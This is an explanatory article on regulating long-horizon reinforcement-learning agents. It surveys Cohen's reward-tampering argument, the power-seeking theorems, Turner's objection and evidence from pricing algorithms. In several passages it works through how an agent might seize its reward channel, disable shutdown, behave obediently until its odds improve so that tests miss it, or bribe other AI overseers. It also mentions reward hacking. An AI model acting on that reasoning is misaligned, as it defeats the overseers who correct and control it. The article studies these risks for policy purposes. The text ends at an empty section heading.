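# Regulating reinforcement-learning agents that pursue reward over long horizons

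## What is a reinforcement-learning agent, and what makes its horizon long?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. Reward is a number the training process gives the system to show how well it has just done. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to games, traffic models, electricity grids and social media feeds, and AI companies now use it to train the language models behind chatbots and coding tools.

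*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable reinforcement-learning agents that plan over long periods, because tests are unlikely to reveal whether such an agent would deceive people or thwart their control. Enforcing the rule would require a way to tell which agents plan far ahead. This is difficult, partly because researchers use the word "horizon" for several different things.

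*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a public-policy white paper, explains the parts of a reinforcement-learning system using an imaginary video app. When the user opens the app, it plays one video after another, and the user can swipe to skip a video. The *agent* is the program that picks the next video, and each pick is an *action*. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on and gets information from, here the users and the stock of videos. The agent observes what a user has watched and skipped, and its *policy* is the rule that turns this history into the next pick. The *reward* could be the minutes the user then spends watching.

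A programmer could write the policy by hand, for example by always showing recent videos on the topic that the user most often watches to the end. But users might tire of that topic, and the app would collect no data on what else they like. With reinforcement learning, the designers choose only the reward and the general form of the policy. The algorithm repeatedly recommends videos, records the watch time and adjusts the policy. Some of its recommendations are videos whose appeal it cannot yet predict.

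Supervised learning, another common kind of machine learning, would use the same records to predict how long a user will watch a given video, and anyone can check the predictions for accuracy. A reinforcement-learning agent picks the video, which affects what the user does next and so changes the data the agent learns from. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that much of the risk arises when designers specify the rewards, actions and observations, before there is any behaviour to inspect.

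### Discounting

A good pick may pay off only later, when a satisfied user comes back. The algorithm therefore maximises the *return*, which is the total reward over time, usually with later reward counted for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the sum is 1/(1 − γ). Researchers call this number the effective horizon because the sum equals the total reward from that many steps without discounting.

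| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead | 200 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 | less than a billionth |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away carry 37% of the total weight, and a reward of 1 that is 200 steps away counts for about 0.13. With γ = 0.9, that same reward counts for almost nothing.

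Suppose the app can show a lurid clip that holds the user for 5 minutes, or a documentary that holds the user for 3 minutes now and brings in another 10 minutes a hundred steps later. With γ = 0.99, the documentary is worth 3 + 10 × 0.37, or about 6.7, which is more than the clip's 5. With γ = 0.9 and the same users, videos and reward, the documentary is worth barely more than 3, so the clip is worth more.

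A horizon can be too short or too long. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, a self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before each stop sign. With too long a horizon, it may learn to crawl well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a crowded junction miles ahead. The formula also measures the horizon in steps rather than hours, so a hundred steps take a few seconds for a thermostat that decides many times a second and more than three months for a program that acts once a day.

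### Episodes and task length

Training usually runs in *episodes*, such as one game, one drive or one conversation. The sum of rewards ends with the episode, so in an episode of 50 steps, nothing that happens after step 50 counts, whatever the value of γ. Developers of language models commonly set γ at or close to 1 and rely on the end of the episode to limit the horizon.

Michael Cohen, the lead author of the *Science* paper, has based a safety proposal on this fact. He explained on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in 2024 that the agent would work with one person in a sealed room, and the episode would end when that person pressed the button to open the door. The agent might understand very well how its answers would affect the outside world. But nothing there could add to the current episode's reward, so an agent that maximised only that reward would have no reason to influence the outside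 world. Cohen conceded that an agent shut in this way cannot deal with the economy quickly and continuously.

When news reports mention an AI model's "time horizon", they normally mean task length, measured by how long a task takes a skilled human, rather than discounting or episodes. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model on each task six times, fits a curve to the success rates, and finds the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts that point at about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025. GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

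METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), examines how far public models might speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months. Faisal relies on a report in The Information, so these figures are second-hand and indicate little more than the order of magnitude.

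These figures are rough, partly because long tasks are expensive to time. In the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR later warned that results above 16 hours on that version were unreliable. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

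The choice of tasks also matters. METR's earlier suites held self-contained problems with answers that a program can score. The November update added tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of them useful.

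Records from inside AI companies also suggest that agents do less well on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares company data on real work with METR's chart, on which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% success on 4-hour tasks. He estimates that the company data put the 80% point at about 9 minutes for Google and, after he adjusted the figure upward, about 16 minutes for OpenAI. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours in November, compared with 23% and 13% in March. Some of the gap between METR's results and the company data arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the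 code can be far quicker, but this probably does not explain all of it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Even a perfect measure of task length would not show what a model pursues. METR's number measures how hard a task is, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person, in fewer actions. A model that had learned only to imitate good engineers might complete a week-long project without ever having received a reward. A video recommender with γ = 0.9999 gives real weight to rewards 10,000 steps away, yet could not do any of METR's tasks. Task length and reward horizon are still related, because an obvious way to make a model good at long tasks is to reward it for finishing them, which lengthens the training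 episodes. A high task length is therefore a good reason to ask a developer how long the episodes were and how the reward worked, but it does not establish either.

### From imitating text to earning reward

A language model first learns to imitate. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. It is not rewarded at this stage for any outcome in the world. Cohen distinguished the ability inside such a model from the ability its output shows. Predicting a human essay very well may take more than human powers of calculation, but the resulting text advances any particular goal only about as well as the human's essay would have. He added that retraining the model toward some other objective might unlock the hidden ability, though he was unsure how easy that would be.

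Developers then added reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. An episode is typically a single answer, so the horizon is short. Cohen had this kind of system in mind in 2024 when he called chatbots reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones". He thought that their reinforcement-learning algorithms were not that good and that their strength came from imitating human text.

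Since then developers have relied much more on tasks that a computer can check. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the right one, or runs tests on the model's code, and issues the reward. No human has to rate each attempt, so the model can make a great many. Developers have extended this approach to long tasks with tools. They build a *training environment*, which is the set of tasks, tools and scoring rules within which the agent learns. One example is a copy of a software project with a command line and a set of tests. The model reads files, makes changes, runs the program and looks at the errors, perhaps hundreds of times, before any reward arrives. Training then has to favour early actions for their much later results, which makes the horizon long in the sense that matters for the argument about control.

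Cohen's "not very strong" is therefore out of date for coding and mathematics. Newsroom America, again following MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in both fields, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it next to pre-training among the big bets behind the model. Cohen's remark is more accurate where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, because there is no easy check to turn into a reward. Today's models still combine reinforcement learning with a base of imitation. METR's scores don't show how much each contributes to a model's behaviour, since they measure only the finished model.

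### Long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues wrote their proposal for *long-term planning agents* (LTPAs), a category that includes more than reinforcement-learning agents. An LTPA is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long horizon. Cohen calls reinforcement-learning agents with long horizons the central example in current research. A program that never learned from reward could also qualify, such as one that searches possible plans for the one that best serves a goal a programmer wrote down. The video app with γ = 0.9 probably would not qualify, because it looks only about ten videos ahead.

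An LTPA is not necessarily dangerous. Cohen said that some would in theory be benign, and even "magnificent", but that nobody has a solid understanding of which ones those are or how to build them.

The definition depends on what designers built the algorithm to do and on how the algorithm ranks plans. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Cohen was a research fellow, describes LTPAs more loosely, as advanced systems capable of strategic thought and action over extended periods. A model could meet that description on ability alone, as shown by a high METR score, whatever its training had rewarded. Neither definition gives a number for "long", so a legislature that wanted to use the term would have to set one.

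### When reward and intention come apart

An objective is *misspecified* when the designers mistakenly choose a reward that measures the wrong thing. Gilbert and colleagues observe that people presumably do not go on Twitter to spend as much time there as possible. If an app rewards its agent for watch time, the agent may learn to serve videos that make people angry, which they watch to the end and then regret.

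*Reward hacking* is when an agent gets high reward without doing what the designers intended. The video agent might discover that eight-hour recordings of rain run all night on the phones of people who have fallen asleep, which adds hundreds of minutes to the count while nobody is watching. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about a current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, finding it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement.

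*Reward tampering* is reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that issues the reward. A video agent with access to the company's servers could overwrite the log of watch time so that every entry showed the maximum. Designers can fix the problem with the rain recordings by measuring attention better, but that does not help once the agent controls the log.

The horizon's length affects whether tampering earns more reward than honest work. Suppose honest work yields 0.5 per step, while breaking into the log takes 50 unrewarded steps and then yields 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, honest work is worth 5 and tampering about 0.05. With γ = 0.99, honest work is worth 50 and tampering about 60, if the break-in succeeds and nobody ever reverses it.

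## Why might an agent that maximises long-run reward resist human control?

In the last example, breaking into the log earned more reward than honest work only if nobody ever reversed the break-in. People who discovered it would probably restore the log and switch the agent off, so to get the extra reward, the agent would also need to stop them. This is the basic reason to expect resistance to control.

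Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) built a more careful argument on this idea in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They considered an idealised agent that learns its goal from its observations, and concluded that it would have an incentive to take over the process that delivers its reward. Cohen and Hutter put the conclusion more starkly in an article for general readers in The Decoder that October, writing that humanity would probably not survive if anyone used a sufficiently capable reinforcement-learning agent.

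Cohen argued on the Center for AI Policy's podcast that advanced reinforcement learners are likely to be extremely good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising expected reward means eliminating potential threats to it. He called this short version of the argument "not quite careful enough" but basically correct. The full argument applies only to agents that meet certain assumptions, and Cohen said that it does not address which agents people are likely to build.

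### The box and the camera

Cohen explained the central step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, and its owners want an AI agent to raise the number. They point a camera at the box. A computer program reads the digits in the picture and passes the result to the agent as its reward. The box is right by definition, so nobody has chosen a reward that measures the wrong thing.

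The agent must learn from experience what brings reward, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. One is that reward equals the number on the box, which Cohen calls the *distal* model. The other is that reward equals the number the camera records, which he calls the *proximal* model because it is closer to the agent's own computation. Both models predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

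The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the distal model but not the proximal one. Improving the world is then at best an indirect way to get reward, compared with keeping a 1 in front of the camera and making sure that nobody ever removes it.

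One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the designers could hold up sheets of paper themselves during training and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal for this, such as a button. A slightly longer hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button, would again fit all the data. He thought that enough such measures might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and he wanted people to investigate this. But he dislikes the term "specification gaming", a common name for reward hacking, because it implies that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. Any reward has to reach the agent through some physical channel, where the agent could interfere.

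Designers could avoid using reward if they could simply tell the agent to make the world better, but Cohen said he had seen no convincing way to turn such an instruction into a program for choosing actions. This point is weaker now that language models act on written instructions, although developers trained them to do so partly with reward.

### The premises and their weak points

The camera story depends on several assumptions about the agent and its situation. Cohen and colleagues state these assumptions, and Cohen discussed most of their weak points.

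They assume that the agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen argues that hard tasks require this. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each, has to spend the first few rounds guessing what earns points and testing its guesses, and can then use what it has learned in the remaining rounds. But much useful work doesn't require this kind of guessing, and Cohen accepts that a system could do some narrow tasks well without reasoning about what it should be doing. A coding model with good habits from a million past exercises may fix the next bug without any theory of where reward comes from. If its training has ended, it no longer receives any reward.

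The agent also has to act rationally when it is unsure, which includes gathering information when the expected benefit outweighs the reward given up to get it. It should test its two hypotheses if they seem about equally plausible, the test sacrifices little reward and the future is long, but not if it thinks one is a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about the next five rewards. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this rule. It judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible model of the world predicts, so it rates radically new plans, such as tampering, as bad. This took deliberate design, however, and he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do seek out information.

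An agent that was certain from the outset that reward came from the task would never run the test. The argument therefore applies only if the agent finds the proximal model plausible enough to be worth testing, which depends on the setting. Cohen thinks a chess program would not meet this condition, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is a far simpler explanation than one that involves planet Earth and a computer simulating a chess game. An agent whose work requires it to understand computers and cameras already has a detailed model of them, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

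People don't fit this premise well. Many would refuse to enter an "experience machine" that gave them whatever mental states they asked for. Cohen agreed that the premise is much less plausible for humans than for reinforcement learners, and said that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. If human learning can make people care about things in the world, perhaps machine training can do the same for an agent. Cohen replied that closed-minded agents perform worse. If an agent has always found a star at the right-hand edge of the screen and becomes certain that the aim is to go right, it fails as soon as the star moves. This is a good argument against fixing on the wrong hypothesis, but an agent that fixed on the star itself would do no worse than an open-minded one until it had a chance to tamper with its reward.

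The agent must also be able to test without losing much reward. Blocking its camera with a sheet of paper would lose it almost none, and Cohen expects that a brilliant agent could usually find an experiment that sacrifices little. The expected loss is larger if people are watching, since overseers who saw the agent block its own camera might switch it off. Testing also sacrifices relatively more for an agent with a short horizon, because the experiment takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about.

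The last requirement is that some course of action available to the agent would succeed. Cohen assumes that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could probably take over the world, that a sufficiently advanced one would discover how, and that it would beat weaker opponents who tried to stop it. One of the hosts objected that large, capable groups of people have tried this and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is very hard. An agent that can only move chess pieces, or only show text to one person in a sealed room, may have no such course of action, however intelligent it is.

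Other AI systems might help people stop the agent. Cohen expects this to fail if those systems are also reinforcement learners, because a more advanced agent could offer to set their reward to the maximum too, and they would have no reason to refuse. His argument assumes that those systems meet the same premises as the agent. He makes an exception for systems that imitate people, since a chain of imitated humans overseeing one another would behave much like a human organisation.

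### Why small-scale tampering would not be enough

The conclusion sounds extravagant partly because there seem to be easier ways for an agent to get its maximum reward. One host asked why it would not just overwrite the relevant memory cell in its own computer. Cohen replied that people could notice and shut it down the next day, so the agent would keep getting high reward for long only if it also kept people away from the computer.

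The agent would also never be completely secure. In Cohen's example, a strict maximiser would build a defence against comets if doing so raised the probability of a million years of maximum reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. The agent could always reduce some further risk by spending more energy, and people need that energy for things like growing food. The harm to people would be a side effect of the agent's precautions. This argument applies only to a strict maximiser. People tend to feel that spending energy is bad in itself, but Cohen said it was unclear how to build that feeling into an agent.

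He also doubts that a less capable agent would attempt a smaller version of the same thing. If it could not take over, people would shut it down for anything that looked bad, so misbehaving would be a poor way to collect long-run reward. The argument is therefore hard to check against weaker systems, because if it is right, agents will cause little visible trouble until they can take over.

### What the horizon does

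A simple choice shows how much depends on the horizon. Suppose that an agent earns 0.8 per step by obeying its overseers. Seizing the reward channel costs 5 once and succeeds with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, the agent gets 1 per step, and if it fails, the agent gets nothing. Over N steps the expected values are:

obeying = 0.8N

seizing = 0.9N − 5

Seizing is worth more when 0.1N is greater than 5, which means when N is greater than 50.

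| Steps (N) | Value of obeying | Value of seizing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 80 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 895 |

An agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps could gain by seizing control when an agent with a horizon of 10 steps would not, even if both had the same abilities, reward and opportunity. If the agent discounts future reward instead of having a fixed number of steps, seizing control breaks even at an effective horizon of 50 steps, or a discount factor of γ = 0.98.

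The threshold depends on the probability p that a seizure succeeds. Seizing yields more expected reward than obeying when the horizon N is greater than 5/(p − 0.8). Better security that cut p to 0.85 would raise the threshold to 100 steps, and at 0.8 or below, obeying would be better over any horizon. A more capable agent with p = 0.99 would need only about 26 steps, so a horizon short enough for one model might be too long for its successor. Raising the reward for obedience also helps. At 0.95 per step, obeying would beat a seizure with p = 0.9 over any horizon.

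An agent might also do better by waiting. Suppose it has 1,000 steps ahead, and its chance of successfully seizing control is 0.7 now but will be 0.95 after 100 steps, perhaps because its owners plan to give it wider access. Seizing control at once is worth 695, obeying throughout is worth 800, and obeying for 100 steps before seizing control is worth 930. During those 100 steps the agent behaves just like one that will always obey, which is one reason to doubt that testing would reveal the difference. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

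### The power-seeking theorem

Cohen's argument is about how an agent learns where its reward comes from. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead asked what the best behaviour for many different rewards has in common. They wanted to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected intelligent agents to seek power and critics who thought those researchers were projecting human instincts onto machines.

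An agent's environment can be modelled as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible return. The power of a state can be defined, roughly, as the average reward per step that an optimal agent could go on to collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, while an agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, because it can choose the better one.

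Suppose an agent that maximises its average reward in the long run can either let people switch it off or enter a building with three rooms and stay forever in any one of them. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the three rooms and the switched-off state. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so in the other 18 the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With 999 rooms and 1,000 different rewards, being switched off would be best in only one case in a thousand.

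The theorem generalises this. If two paths lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other, then for most reward functions an agent that maximises average reward does at least as well by heading for the larger set. "Most" here means that if any reward function's values are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions strictly favour the larger set as strictly favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which a player who dies at once can reach only a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

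The horizon matters here too. The main theorem is about agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0 considers only the next state, so the number of states reachable after it generally doesn't affect the agent's choice. Turner and colleagues also proved results for discount factors in between, but these require symmetries that few environments have. For γ close to 1, they only conjectured that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

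The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an optimal policy. It also counts every shuffle equally, while designers choose a reward function with some care. In the three-room example, they could give the 4 to the switched-off state. The 18 in 24 is therefore not an estimate of how likely a real agent is to resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to specify good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find ones that create no harmful incentive. They wrote that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they did not yet understand when seeking power would mean disempowering others.

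The assumption that the agent's policy is optimal is the hardest to apply to real systems. An optimal policy is the best possible policy in every state. Training finds a policy that does well in the situations it has met, which may tell us little about what it will do when it first gets a chance to disable its off switch. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) loosens the assumption by extending the result to any decision-making method that depends on the expected utility of outcomes, whether or not its decisions are optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also by Turner, applies this to trained agents and concludes that learned policies tend to seek power for most reward functions "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on.

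### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent tries to obtain. During training, reward strengthens the internal processes that led to the rewarded action, so that similar situations trigger them again. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes at work at that moment, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but its training has never strengthened any tendency to seek the button. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually turn the robot into one that presses buttons and neglects rubbish.

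Turner reserves the term "reward optimiser" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. High scores in training cannot show this preference, because reward and the finished task usually come together in training. If agents are rewarded for putting rubbish in bins, selecting them for getting reward also selects them for putting rubbish in bins and, if all the bins are red, for heading towards red objects. One of Hear This Idea's hosts compared this to a breeder who keeps the best performer from each litter and gets dogs that do the trick well, though no dog ever learns about the selection. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception.

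If Turner is right, the argument about the camera fails for many trained systems. The robot could work out exactly where its reward comes from and still have no motive to control that source.

Cohen replied that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks needs something to tell it what to pursue in each one, such as the score in a new video game. Whatever the agent treats as evidence about its goal plays the role of reward, and the agent could interfere with it. For example, a chatbot that tries to make its user say "perfect, that's great" might tamper with what its microphone picks up. Cohen also questioned whether an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to. He thinks some of the disagreement is verbal, since "it believes that reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" can describe the same agent. His reply is most convincing for agents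 that have to discover their goal as they work, and less so for agents that receive clear written instructions, because they have less to discover.

Cohen pointed out that evolution is slow and learns only from real lives. Sperm banks have not existed long enough to affect it. A reinforcement-learning algorithm with a model of the world can simulate situations in which a habit no longer earns reward, and correct the habit before any such situation arises.

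How much this matters depends on the algorithm. Turner was mainly discussing methods that strengthen past behaviour without a model of the world, and he accepts that an idealised agent that explicitly calculates the plan with the most reward would pursue reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, the pseudonymous writer gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The poster wanted proofs or experiments that would settle the disagreement.

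It also matters whether the agent is still learning. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum essay, points out that an agent whose training has stopped acts only on the goals it already has, while feedback keeps shaping the goals of a continually learning agent as it acts. An agent that has stopped learning has no live reward signal to seize, although it could still have learned to seek something like one.

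Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward, including stories of AI systems that chase it, before its reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that standard training alone will not produce a system that reliably prefers reward to the task.

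Recent evidence suggests that a model may have something like the proximal model of its reward without exploiting it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examines models on coding tasks scored by an imperfect evaluator. A judge reads each model's reasoning and separately rates how much the model considers whether its solution is correct and how much it predicts what the evaluator will accept. Training models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters appears to make them better at predicting what the evaluator will accept, while safety behaviour can partly keep this ability from leading to reward hacking. Researchers have also seen plenty of reward hacking, which the next section covers, but it does not settle this dispute. A model that writes code only to pass the tests may be pursuing reward, or it may have learned that passing the tests is the task.

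### Other goals, similar incentives

Suppose Turner is right and the robot has acquired a lasting goal of putting rubbish in bins. It cannot do this after people switch it off, and it will do less of it if they retrain it for something else. Staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any goal. This idea, called *instrumental convergence*, predates both the theorem and Cohen's paper. The earlier arithmetic still applies if 0.8 now stands for the rubbish the robot clears per step under supervision, and 1 for what it would clear if nobody could interrupt it. With the other numbers unchanged, escaping supervision again becomes worthwhile after 50 steps.

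An agent can have an incentive to resist control without caring about reward at all, if it plans far enough ahead and its goal differs from what people want. This is the main reply to Turner's objection, and it explains why Cohen, Kolt and colleagues wrote their proposal for long-term planning agents in general. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formally describes the difference between the agent's goal and what people want. The designer's true preferences about outcomes are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation of them.

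In that model, the value of an outcome does not depend on how the agent brought it about. People often care about the means too, so someone may want a clean street and still refuse to lock up a supervisor to get it. If training gave an agent a similar commitment to staying within its instructions, escaping supervision would violate that commitment, even if the agent could then clear more rubbish. Some goals also make a takeover pointless. Cohen mentioned an agent that truly aims at a person's satisfaction and might ruin that satisfaction by taking over the world to protect it.

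The reply therefore holds only if training produces an agent with a lasting, somewhat wrong goal about outcomes and no such commitment restrains that goal. This is more plausible than training producing an agent devoted to its own reward signal, but it is still a claim about what training does, and no theorem proves it.

The argument shows that taking control can be the best plan for a capable agent with a long horizon, even if its designers measured exactly what they cared about. It doesn't establish how likely any real system is to be such an agent. The premises about competence become more plausible as AI models complete longer tasks. But researchers have to study trained models to find out what they pursue when doing the intended task isn't what earns the most reward.

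## What have reward-trained systems done in experiments and in use?

The effect of a long horizon is easiest to see in a simple program whose reward and discount factor researchers choose. Economists have built such programs to study pricing, where profit is an obvious reward. Many sellers already let software set their prices. In a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

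### Pricing algorithms

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put a learning program in charge of each of two competing firms in a simulated market. In every period, both firms simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, which ranged from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the price a monopolist would charge.

The programs used Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning method that keeps a table with one number for every action in every situation. The number is the program's current estimate of the return from taking that action there. A situation in this market was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program corrected the entry for the price it had just charged:

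new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how fast new experience replaces old, and γ is the discount factor. At first the programs picked prices at random. Over time they experimented less and charged the price with the highest estimate more often. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and treated a session as finished once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

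They measured the outcome with a number they called the profit gain:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit measure is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly. It was between 0.7 and 0.9 across all the learning and exploration rates tested. Prices almost always settled above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly level. One common final price was 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make, roughly a fifth more than the competitive price of about 1.47.

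High prices could mean only that the programs had learned badly. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that learning programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than farsighted ones, and such programs cannot be enforcing an agreement to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested for punishment by forcing one program to undercut its rival for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the punishment made undercutting unprofitable.

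The threat of a price war deters only a program that gives weight to future profit. At the standard setting of γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 periods, the profit gain was about 85%. It fell smoothly as Calvano and colleagues lowered γ, reaching 16% at γ = 0.35, an effective horizon of about one and a half periods. Most of that 16% may be an artefact, since rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available option would alone produce a gain of about 12%. Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly again, contrary to theory. Calvano and colleagues suspect this is because γ also affects how fast the program learns. Apart from this exception, the experiment is direct evidence that a longer horizon can change what a learning program does while its reward stays the same.

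The result held under many changes to the market. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four, although human players in comparable experiments have rarely colluded in groups that large. Firms that entered and left at random disrupted collusion the most, and undercutting was then often profitable. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the gain dropped from 85% to about 20% before it recovered, because most of the cooperation the programs had learned with one rival did not carry over to another.

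A session also took hundreds of thousands of periods of learning to settle, which would be several years if firms changed prices every few minutes. Prices started to rise well before that, and firms could do some of the training in simulation.

Later work has disputed how general the finding is. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021) found that prices stayed much closer to the competitive level if the programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replied that the programs in that study explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites research in which collusion disappeared once the programs explored enough, and finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely. The critical review *Algorithmic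 collusion* (2021) rates the original experiment's evidence as only weakly positive, and describes a test in which a more advanced program exploited a Q-learning rival instead of colluding with it.

Pricing programs can reach high prices without threatening each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes learning programs that do so when their ability to explore is limited, even though they have too little memory to punish rivals. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning firms lock in a high price once they stop experimenting. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), however, finds a pattern of reward and punishment in more modern programs. Customers pay too much in either case, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the argument that the harm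 comes from the prices rather than the strategy behind them. But only the programs that punish show an agent giving up immediate profit for later profit.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose at adopting stations with nearby competitors, but not at those without. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both had adopted. One would expect this pattern if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. But the researchers did not know which algorithms the software used, so the study cannot show that learning from reward caused the increase.

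### Recommender systems

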